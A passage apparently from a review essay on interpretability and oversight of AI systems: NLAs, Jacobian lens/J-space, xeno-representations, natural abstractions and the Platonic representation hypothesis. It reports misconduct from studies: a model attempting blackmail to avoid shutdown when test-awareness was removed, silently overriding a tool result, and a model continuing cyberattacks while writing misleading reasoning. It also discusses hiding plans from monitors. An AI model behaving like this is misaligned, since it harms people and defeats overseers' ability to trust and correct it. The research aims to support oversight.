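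Agreement between methods that work differently is useful too. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and ignored the tool. An attribution graph also showed the earlier answer outweighing the calculator's. The graph does not depend on a verbalizer's choice of words, so it is unlikely to repeat its mistakes.

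### How much an accurate reconstruction proves

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, which a text can do without describing the activation accurately. If a passage concerns the Joseon dynasty, an explanation that names the wrong Joseon king still points the reconstructor to the right dynasty. The explanation earns its reward because the name suggests the dynasty, even though the claim about the king is false.

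Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately in one released NLA. The reconstructor had to judge which of two explanations better fitted a real activation. When the alternative came from a different conversation, it chose the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing given that there were 35 cases. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original explanations were true, but such explanations contain false claims, which may have made the task harder. On the other hand, the reconstructor could compare each explanation with the real activation, which a human overseer could not do.

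Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and an explanation correctly narrows this down to east or west. The reconstructor must output one guess. If it guesses east, it is exactly right half the time and as wrong as possible the other half, so its average squared error is the same as without the explanation. Lek and colleagues therefore give the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the text, so that ruling out north and south improves its guess. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in confabulation.

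A rising FVE therefore does not reliably show that an NLA is becoming more useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that early in training, explanations got better at revealing a model's unspoken methods in mathematics, but they then got worse while reconstruction kept improving. Developers who train only for reconstruction could make their tool less useful without their main measure showing it.

High reconstruction accuracy shows that a few hundred tokens of English can carry most of the variation in these activations from one copy of a model to another. This counts against the idea that a language model's internal states are almost entirely untranslatable. But the reconstructor already has the target model's knowledge. If an explanation of Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis mentioned a chain of theta lifts, that phrase might be enough for the reconstructor but teach most people nothing. A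 mathematician could look the term up, because people invented it. For a concept that no person has ever had, the verbalizer would have to coin a word or piece together a description, and a reconstructor that already had the concept might be able to reconstruct the activation from either. People would know that they had understood the concept only if they could use it themselves, as the grandmasters had to do on new positions.

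## How much of Claude's internal activity can be put into words

A natural language autoencoder is meant to describe everything in an activation, but its verbalizer's output includes made-up details. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, took a narrower approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated which words an activation inclines the model to say, now or later, directly from the network instead of having another model write the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the states they found this way made up less than a tenth of the activity, but multi-step reasoning depended heavily on them.

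### From an activation to a list of words

At every token, a language model holds a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed output table to score every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same table to the lists in earlier layers. It works well near the end of the network but often produces noise in earlier layers, where the network stores information in a different format.

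The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of format:

1. Choose a layer and calculate how a tiny change to each number in its activations would alter the final list, both at the same token and at every later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the table over the positions in 1,000 short passages of text.
3. To read a new activation, multiply it by the average table and then by the model's output table.
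4. Sort the vocabulary by score and read the top few words.

In symbols, if *h* is an activation in the chosen layer, *h*′ the final list at the same or a later token, and *W* the output table, then

*J* = E[∂*h*′ / ∂*h*]  and  scores = *W* · norm(*J* *h*)

where E is the average and "norm" a rescaling that the model always applies before its output table.

The averaging separates what a state is about from how the model uses it in a particular passage. Suppose a direction stands for spiders. Strengthening it might make "eight" more likely in a riddle about legs and "scream" more likely in a story about a bathroom. Only "spider" becomes more likely in many kinds of passages, so it stands out in the average.

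Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new step 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

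To work, the swap of the hidden step "spider" had to happen earlier in the network than the swap of the answer "eight". This suggests that the model uses the step to compute the answer, and that the first swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction contains some "eight". The lens can also show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list at successively later layers.

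### Less than a tenth of the variation

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a sum of enough of these directions can reproduce any activation. The directions therefore don't pick out a separate part of the network, as a smaller subspace would.

Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of a limited number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. In three dimensions, with a limit of two directions, the J-space would be a collection of flat wedges that meet at the origin, and most points would lie in the gaps between them. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

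The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. About 25 J-space directions were typically active at once, but many represented aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer.

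Natural language autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation for other Claude models, compared with 10% for the J-space. An autoencoder can use a few paragraphs to describe a text's topic, style and grammar, and its reconstructor fills in much of the rest from what it learned in training, whereas the J-space allows only single tokens and simple addition. Gurnee and colleagues built an intermediate version, the oracle lens, which uses a trained copy of Haiku 4.5 to propose short phrases. It covered 31% on average, after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions. How much of Claude's activity can be put into words therefore depends on how many words are allowed and how much the reconstructor fills in.

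A small share of the variation can still have a large effect on behaviour. To test this, the researchers built directions for many concepts without using the lens, from activations recorded just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept. Only 6–7% of a typical direction lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space parts of two concepts' directions, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, adjusted to the same strength.

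The results for reasoning were similar but less extreme. On 90 questions with a hidden step, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values fixed, its success rate fell from 28% to 6%. So the remainder apparently worked mostly by changing what entered the J-space in later layers.

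### Claude with its strongest words removed

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would disrupt its silent reasoning and not its output. Anthropic's summary for the public, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), overstates this by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely.

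Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and it classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the researchers intervened on the widest band of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller, unmodified Haiku 4.5.

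A more precise experiment changed one piece of knowledge. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Every task that followed required the model to recognise the passage as Spanish.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
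| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently also stores the language elsewhere, in a form it uses to write but not to answer questions about the language. It treats line length similarly. Claude keeps count of the characters so that it can break lines in the right place, but numbers appear in the lens when someone asks how long the line is, not when Claude is simply continuing a text.

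### Grounds for optimism

These experiments suggest that practised skills run outside the J-space, while steps that the model must combine in a new way pass through states that people can read as words. A dangerous plan would presumably need many such steps. If the same were true of a superhuman system, overseers could follow the part of its thinking that matters most to them and ignore most of the rest.

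Even a few words can be useful, as one test shows. Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds, but its recognition that this was a test had evidently explained some of its good behaviour.

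The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give a reason to expect the same arrangement in stronger systems. They helped develop global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to all its specialised circuits at once, and that people are conscious of whatever is in that selection. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it. They suggest that any system, biological or artificial, may develop something similar if it has to chain steps of reasoning and reuse intermediate results.

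But a workspace can contain more than words, as the human one does with images and planned movements. Gurnee and colleagues think Claude's may be verbal because all Claude can do is produce tokens, and they predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part. A future system that acts mainly by means other than producing tokens might therefore have a workspace that is harder to read. They also do not know how the J-space changes as models grow, so their results are little evidence for or against the growth claim.

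### What a list of words leaves out

Much of what makes a system superhuman may be practised skill, which bypasses the J-space. Claude counts characters without using the J-space because it has predicted the ends of a vast number of lines. A system that had designed a vast number of proteins might judge a new one in the same way, and the lens would then show its verdict but not the basis for it. Gurnee and colleagues similarly worry that a harmful behaviour could become automatic and stop showing up in the lens if training rewarded it often enough.

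Dehaene and Naccache note that human introspection is limited in the same way. It works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking, and people readily invent explanations for the rest. The two researchers suspect that the J-space has similar limits, and cite an earlier finding that when a language model adds two numbers, its explanation of its method has little to do with how it got the result.

The method also cannot discover a concept that has no word, because it starts from the vocabulary. The hidden steps in the main tests all had names that fit into a single token. When a step needed several tokens, as "photosynthesis" does, the lens performed much worse and might show only "phot". A variant with directions for about 12,700 common words largely solved that problem, but somebody still had to supply the word list. The oracle lens needs no list, but it can only produce phrases. At best, a concept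 that nobody has named would appear as an odd mixture of familiar words.

Such mixtures may already occur. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could make no sense of the top words. They do not know whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name or real content they failed to recognise, and they have not measured how often this happens. Even a readable list does not show how its entries are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct inference or a mistaken one.

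However, a state outside the J-space is not necessarily alien. When the researchers compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, at most about 15% of the entries in any layer matched a small number of lens directions, leaving aside entries that prompt the next token. The others included entries for the first digit of a page range in a citation, the variable in a loop that counts down, and the section headings of academic papers. These are easy to understand, although the lens provides no names for them. Much of the remaining 90% of the variation may consist of such bookkeeping.

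### Studying a state that nobody can name

Pierucci and colleagues' counting argument showed only that a network has more possible properties than people have descriptions. They also propose a practical distinction between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers can know where a state occurs, measure how strongly it is active and predict what will happen if they change it, all without being able to say what it means. *Xeno-Interpretability* uses the term "xeno-representations" for states that people cannot interpret because they have no adequate concept for them.

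A candidate has to meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing it alters the model's computation or behaviour in a consistent way, and equally large random changes do not.
- Attempts to describe it in words give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

The search therefore starts with the model, and researchers try to interpret what they find only at the end. Pierucci and colleagues recommend looking for candidates in one set of data and testing them on another, since anyone who examines enough directions will find some with striking effects by chance. They would also map how a candidate relates to other states, such as which ones lie close to it. This could give researchers a detailed picture of a state they cannot put into words.

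For example, they imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly fits all four, but the model might be using a more exact relation that people have no term for.

All their examples are hypothetical. The closest thing to a confirmed case is probably the AlphaZero chess concepts that Schut and colleagues could not fully describe, and even those seemed partly learnable from examples.

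The third condition is also hard to establish, because nobody can prove that a failure to describe something is permanent. The small network that learned modular arithmetic would have met all three conditions until somebody recognised the Fourier transforms in it. If many capable people tried for years to describe a candidate and failed, that would be good evidence for the comprehension claim, but researchers have hardly begun to look for such candidates.

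### Finding what one already has a name for

Pierucci and colleagues argue that published interpretability research keeps finding familiar ideas because its methods are built to detect human concepts. A probe needs labelled examples, and other methods start with a list of visual concepts or a written description of a character trait. Even when a method uses no labels, researchers usually judge its results by whether people can name them. The paper compares this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. One possible explanation is that astronomers have been looking in the wrong places.

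This is a fair warning against concluding from Claude's many readable features that nearly all its features are readable. It is a weaker reason to expect alien ones. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that language models learn mainly from human writing, so we should expect a large overlap with human concepts. Some methods are also less selective than others. Sparse autoencoders train without labels, and researchers could describe a random sample of their entries and publish the failures along with the successes.

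Suppression experiments can get around the bias. If researchers remove everything they can name and the model performs a task as well as before, it must be relying on something unnamed or on a backup for what they removed. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the strongest words destroyed multi-step reasoning about familiar facts, which suggests that unnamed states could not support that reasoning alone. Nobody has reported the same experiment on a task at which a model clearly outperforms every expert, such as finding a new proof. If a model performed such a task equally well after the removal, the growth claim and the comprehension claim would both be more plausible.

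An internal state that can't be put into words could still be useful to an overseer. If activation along some direction reliably increased before a system did something harmful, a monitor could raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the direction meant. Pierucci and colleagues accept that control may sometimes have to come before understanding. This kind of monitoring resembles the Alignment Research Center's anomaly detection, and it would share the difficulty of deciding when to raise the alarm.

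### When the working is on the page

A model can do only a limited number of steps in its layers before it must produce a token. For longer reasoning, it writes intermediate results down and reads them back. This written working partly replaces the J-space. When the strongest words in their J-space were removed, models did much better on school mathematics problems if they wrote out the steps than if they answered directly. To follow a long chain of reasoning, overseers therefore need the written text as well as the activations, and training could make that text less readable too.

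In the work that Pierucci and colleagues review, the clearest evidence of such drift comes from agents that exchange messages. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that had first learned to communicate in a human language drifted substantially from it once they were rewarded only for succeeding at a task. Kottur and colleagues found that agents could reach near-perfect scores with a code that people could hardly interpret. The receiving agents in these experiments could still use the messages, so the drift was not mere decay. Extra training constraints on grammar and meaning could limit it.

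A reasoning model rewarded only for correct final answers is under a similar pressure, because the reward does not require its notes to be clear to anyone else. But unlike those agents, it writes for itself, and it starts with a far better command of human language. The experiments therefore show that useful drift is possible, but not how far it has gone in current models. Counting strange words would not be enough to measure it. Researchers could paraphrase the strange passages in plain language, or delete them, and check whether the model still reached the right answer. If deleting them lowered accuracy but paraphrasing did not, the passages would contain ordinary content in an unusual style. If both lowered accuracy, the paraphrase would have lost some of what the model used.

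So far, the best-documented problems with the written reasoning of deployed systems have had other causes. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated a 2026 attack in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. It had roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Many were extremely long, and Pierucci and colleagues report that the amount of text made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

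They also describe a case in which the text was clear but may have been misleading. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite encountering substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the truth more obvious did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Its interpretability team found weak evidence that, in some cases, the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

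## Do independently trained networks learn the same concepts as people?

Researchers keep finding representations of familiar things inside networks, such as London boroughs, Othello discs and Fourier transforms. Pierucci and colleagues suspect this is because the methods look for familiar things. John Wentworth's more hopeful explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds will mostly arrive at the same ones. If this is true, ontology mismatch has a limit, and people could follow much of a superhuman system's thinking in terms they already have or could learn.

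### The temperature and pressure of a gas

A cubic millimetre of air contains about 25 million billion molecules. Suppose someone knows the position and velocity of every molecule in one corner of a sealed box and wants to predict how the gas behaves in the opposite corner. Collisions scramble nearly all of these details almost at once, so they are useless a short distance away. Anyone predicting the gas from a distance needs its temperature, which is how energetic the molecules are on average, and its pressure, which is how hard they push on the walls. Hardly anything else about the molecules helps.

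According to the hypothesis, only a small summary of most systems' details affects anything far away, and a mind with limited memory will do best by tracking that summary, whatever the mind is made of. Everyday concepts may work the same way. A person who recognises an oak from a few leaves can predict its bark, acorns and size in fifty years without knowing about its individual cells.

### When one mind's concept can be worked out from another's

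Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. They start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two separate regions of the gas. Each agent uses some hidden variable, called a latent, to explain why the two parts are related. The theorem states when Alice can be certain that her latent, Λ, could be worked out from Bob's, whichever latent he uses. Λ must meet two conditions:

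- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, one part provides no further information about the other: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Bob's latent has to meet only the first.

Temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. The molecules in a single cubic millimetre determine it to within a few billionths, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of another. In a sealed box with a known amount of gas, the pressure follows from the temperature. If the amount of gas is unknown, the latent must also include the pressure, because otherwise a pressure reading in one region would still provide information about the other.

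Redundancy is sufficient because it means that each part carries the information in Λ. Everything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines Λ. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use a complete description of *X*₁ as his latent. Alice can be certain that his latent determines Λ only if Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from *X*₂ alone.

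If the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, its conclusion still holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit would be complete uncertainty. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

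Wentworth and Lorell also give two informal reasons why minds would settle on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that fully explains how the parts are related, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which suits a system that must work with incomplete evidence.

This helps the owner in the diamond-in-the-vault thought experiment. If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent of ordinary observations, a machine that predicts those observations as well as the owner does must contain information about whether the diamond is there, even if it reasons in terms of quantum fields. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit how long it could be.

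The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not the reverse, so Bob's may contain much that hers does not. People could therefore recover their own natural concepts from a superhuman system without being able to understand its other concepts. The theorem also applies only where both agents make the same predictions, but people would build a superhuman system largely because it predicts some things better than they can.

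### Comparing nearest neighbours

Whether trained networks settle on the same concepts is an empirical question. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that they increasingly do, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to the pictures and text a network receives.

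Huh and colleagues compared networks by their neighbours. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and recorded the activations. For each picture *i*, they found the *k* other pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model, *Vᵢ*, and the *k* items whose captions had the most similar activations in the language model, *Lᵢ*. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

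score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*Vᵢ* ∩ *Lᵢ*| / *k*

With ten neighbours each, a photograph of a lighthouse scores 0.2 if two of its neighbours are the same in both models.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models, even though it had never processed a picture. A separate comparison of 78 vision models found that the ones able to solve more visual tasks had more similar representations, while the representations of weak models differed in many ways.

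However, the highest agreement between vision and language models was only about 0.16. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, but it means more than eight in ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Some of it arises because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and more detailed captions raised the score.

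Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. These causes apply best to general systems. They acknowledge that a system with one specialised job, such as predicting protein structures, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with how anything else represents the world.

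### Shuffling the captions

Large networks can look more alike than small ones for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, many similarity measures give wide networks a positive score even on unrelated data, and some networks in these comparisons had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks, such as a pair with 24 and 40 layers and therefore 960 possible comparisons, have more chances to match by luck.

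To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the captions no longer matched the pictures. They repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how closely each measure followed the language model's ability.

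| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How well one set of points can be rotated onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Better networks are therefore more similar in which things they represent as close together, but the distances between those neighbours still differed, and there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of their representations is converging. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that networks converge on which things are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

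*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, not between local and global structure. For each network, the researchers found the set of links with the shortest total length that joins all the items. These links matched more closely between more capable networks, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. The trend weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the links to match more closely. The matching links suggest that some large-scale structure converges too, but at least half of the links are local, because the shortest set always joins each item to its nearest neighbour.

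Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank criteria for agreement from weak to strong. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis claims complete agreement, but the evidence for it meets only one of the weakest criteria, overlapping neighbours. Weak agreement can still be useful for interpretability. If a network groups things roughly as people do, a label people give to a few examples will probably fit similar examples too, which is what a probe depends on.

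### Vision models that people and monkeys can test

Networks could become more like each other without becoming more like people. One test is to ask people whether the parts of better networks are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units in nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between one million and 400 million images.

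Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new pictures and picked the one they thought would activate the unit more. People chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the score varied little between networks. Networks whose decisions resembled people's more closely were no easier to interpret.

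Even the 80% accuracy is inflated, because the two new pictures were the most extreme examples available. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, accuracy fell sharply. But they tested only single units, so they could not have detected clearer concepts that larger networks might hold in superposition.

Another test compares networks with animal brains. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and an animal, fit a simple formula that predicts the activity of the animal's neurons from the network's activations, and check its predictions on new pictures. For years, networks that recognised objects better also gave better predictions of neural activity. Huh and colleagues cite this work as a sign that networks and brains are converging.

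In vision, the trend has reversed. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps primates recognise objects. The more accurate the networks were on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the worse they predicted the neurons' responses. The most accurate networks responded strongly to the backgrounds of pictures, while the neurons responded mainly to faces, objects and things associated with faces. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, at many positions, but three other sets of recordings showed the same decline.

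*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that networks became better at predicting the neurons' responses until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained about half of the variation in those responses. Beyond that accuracy, their predictions became worse. EVA-02, which outperforms people at recognising objects, matched the neurons no better than a network from four years earlier.

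A comparison with people showed a similar reversal. In an online game, players marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. As networks improved, they first came to rely on the same parts and later on different ones, such as background textures and labels.

Some of the networks' new strategies are easy to understand, although Linsley and colleagues describe them as "often inscrutable". A network that recognises a kind of picture by its watermark works differently from human vision, but anyone can understand the strategy once someone points it out. A network can therefore become less like a brain without becoming incomprehensible.

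The decline is also avoidable. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues retrained six networks, penalizing them for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, and the method does not require giving up accuracy. The mismatch evidently came from how developers had trained the networks.

### Language models and the brain

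*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, applies the Platonic hypothesis to brains. If brains share the representation that networks are approaching, larger language models should match brain activity better. The evidence suggests that the match improves with model size at first but soon stops improving.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight language models through training, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They used the models' activations to predict activity in the brain's language network, a group of areas that respond selectively to language. The match improved early in training, as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Once the models predicted words better than people, further gains in word prediction no longer came with a closer match to the brain.

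Larger models seem to predict brain activity better only up to a certain size. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with three billion parameters predicted the scans about as well as models with up to 14 billion, and clearly better than models with one to 1.5 billion.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models match brains better. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that they did within each design it examined. *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025) finds no benefit from size, and perhaps a decline, after correcting for the longer lists of numbers that larger models supply. A longer list makes it easier to fit a formula to the brain data, whether or not the model has learned anything relevant,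 so studies without this correction may overstate the benefit of size.

The levelling off does not show that large models have begun to think in alien concepts. The language network handles mainly the rules of language, and people reason and remember facts largely with other parts of the brain. A model's new abilities might have counterparts there that these studies did not measure. The match between models and the brain is also an insensitive measure. When Oota and colleagues compressed their models, the models became worse at grammar and at following a discourse, but most still predicted the scans about as well. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that even untrained models matched the brain about half as well as trained ones.

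Reading times are a simpler comparison. People slow down at words they do not expect, and a language model's probabilities measure how unexpected each word is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), another review, notes that larger models predict these delays less well. One plausible reason is that fewer words are unexpected to a model trained on far more text than any person has read. That would make the model less like a human reader without giving it any concepts that people lack.

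Even a close match would not show that a model works as a brain does, because different mechanisms can produce the same result, as they do in a pendulum clock and a quartz watch. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) attributes most of the similarity between models and brains to their producing similar results, and reports no evidence that they use the same mechanism.

### How much of Olah's curve still rises

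Chris Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer. The only direct test, by Zimmermann and colleagues, found no improvement in interpretability between GoogLeNet and much newer vision models. Comparisons with brains show that networks become more brain-like as they improve, but only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet for vision models and a few billion parameters for language models, which is earlier than Olah's curve would suggest. The trend he expected seems to be real for weak models but can't be relied on for strong ones.

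The decline in vision networks' similarity to monkeys' neurons is the closest anyone has come so far to measuring the curve's final fall. It gives the growth claim some support, because it shows that a network's categories can drift away from those of primates as it improves. But it doesn't measure how easily people can understand a network. Developers can also reverse the drift by retraining networks when they know which human categories they want to preserve, though they would have no such guide for a concept that people had never had.

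### From agreement among networks to understanding by people

Even if the Platonic hypothesis is right and all strong networks converge, they might not converge on human concepts. As Pierucci and colleagues point out, two networks could independently learn the same distinction without any person having a concept for it. Results for vision suggest how this could happen. Huh and colleagues found that the strongest vision models agreed most with one another, while Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate ones agreed less with monkeys. The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough. But networks trained on similar photographs from the internet could well all learn to use backgrounds and watermarks that brains ignore.

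Similar structure also doesn't guarantee similar meaning, which is the main objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique. A family tree and a company's organisation chart can have the same shape, although one shows descent and the other shows who reports to whom. Networks might likewise place the same items close together for different reasons.

Training on human data could explain much of the overlap between networks' concepts and people's. Language models learn from what people write, so they would pick up human categories even if other categories described the world equally well. Image data also carries human influence, because people choose what to photograph and cameras record colour in three channels designed for human eyes. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even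 if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Some evidence suggests that human text is not the whole explanation. Huh and colleagues estimated colour similarity from how often colours appear near each other in small photographs, without using any text. The resulting arrangement roughly matched the one people perceive, as did the arrangement learned by models trained only on text. The cameras may still have contributed to the match. AlphaZero is a cleaner example because it learned many human chess concepts without any human games, though chess is a much smaller domain than the world people live in.

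### What defenders of the hypothesis reply

Wentworth and Lorell argue that people must form most of their concepts before they have words for them. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, even though those examples fit a vast number of possible meanings, so it must already have narrowed down the candidates by observing the world. If so, human writing mostly records concepts that any learner would form by observing the world, and a language model that picks them up from text is learning something about the world. The argument is reasonable, but babies also have similar brains and bodies, which could narrow down the candidates in ways that a machine's design would not.

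Defenders can also argue that it doesn't matter if networks share human concepts only because they learned from human text. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, considers the possibility that learning a human language involves learning the categories built into it. If so, a superhuman system that began by learning from human text would have human concepts. But it might stop relying on them if later training rewarded it only for results.

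The same essay reproduces Olah's curve and suggests that the final fall may happen for some concepts but not others. Concepts of visible things, such as dogs and chairs, will probably stay shared, because a more advanced system may have no better way to identify dogs than by the features people already use. But physicists have replaced their basic concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, and a system that outperformed them would probably replace them again. It might also invent concepts for activities that people don't take part in, just as nobody would need the concept of a pawn without chess.

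Old scientific concepts can partly survive the arrival of new ones. Wentworth and Lorell cite general relativity, which reduces to Newton's theory under ordinary conditions, and suggest that natural latents show which parts of an old theory will survive in a new one. If so, an engineer could still find forces and temperatures in a superhuman physicist's new theory. People can also learn concepts that are alien at first. Temperature was once new to science, and people learned it because it helped them predict things they could check.

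An overseer most needs to know whether concepts such as deception are natural in this sense. The redundancy condition requires that separate pieces of evidence each be enough to reveal a natural latent, but a system that hides a plan well will leave as little evidence of it in its behaviour as it can. An overseer who sees only that behaviour therefore cannot rely on the theorem. The system's activations may reveal more, because the system has to use the plan repeatedly to carry it out.

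## Finding a hidden goal without following the model's expertise

Suppose a chess master has taken money to lose a game. A spectator who barely knows the rules could not tell from the moves, because a strong player can lose in ways that look like honest mistakes. But if the spectator overheard the master on the phone to a bookmaker, the plan would be obvious.

The main reply to the completeness assumption is that an auditor may be able to find out what an AI system is trying to do without understanding what it knows. This works only if the system's goal, like the phone call, is somewhere people can find it and in terms they can follow.

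### Replacing the goal

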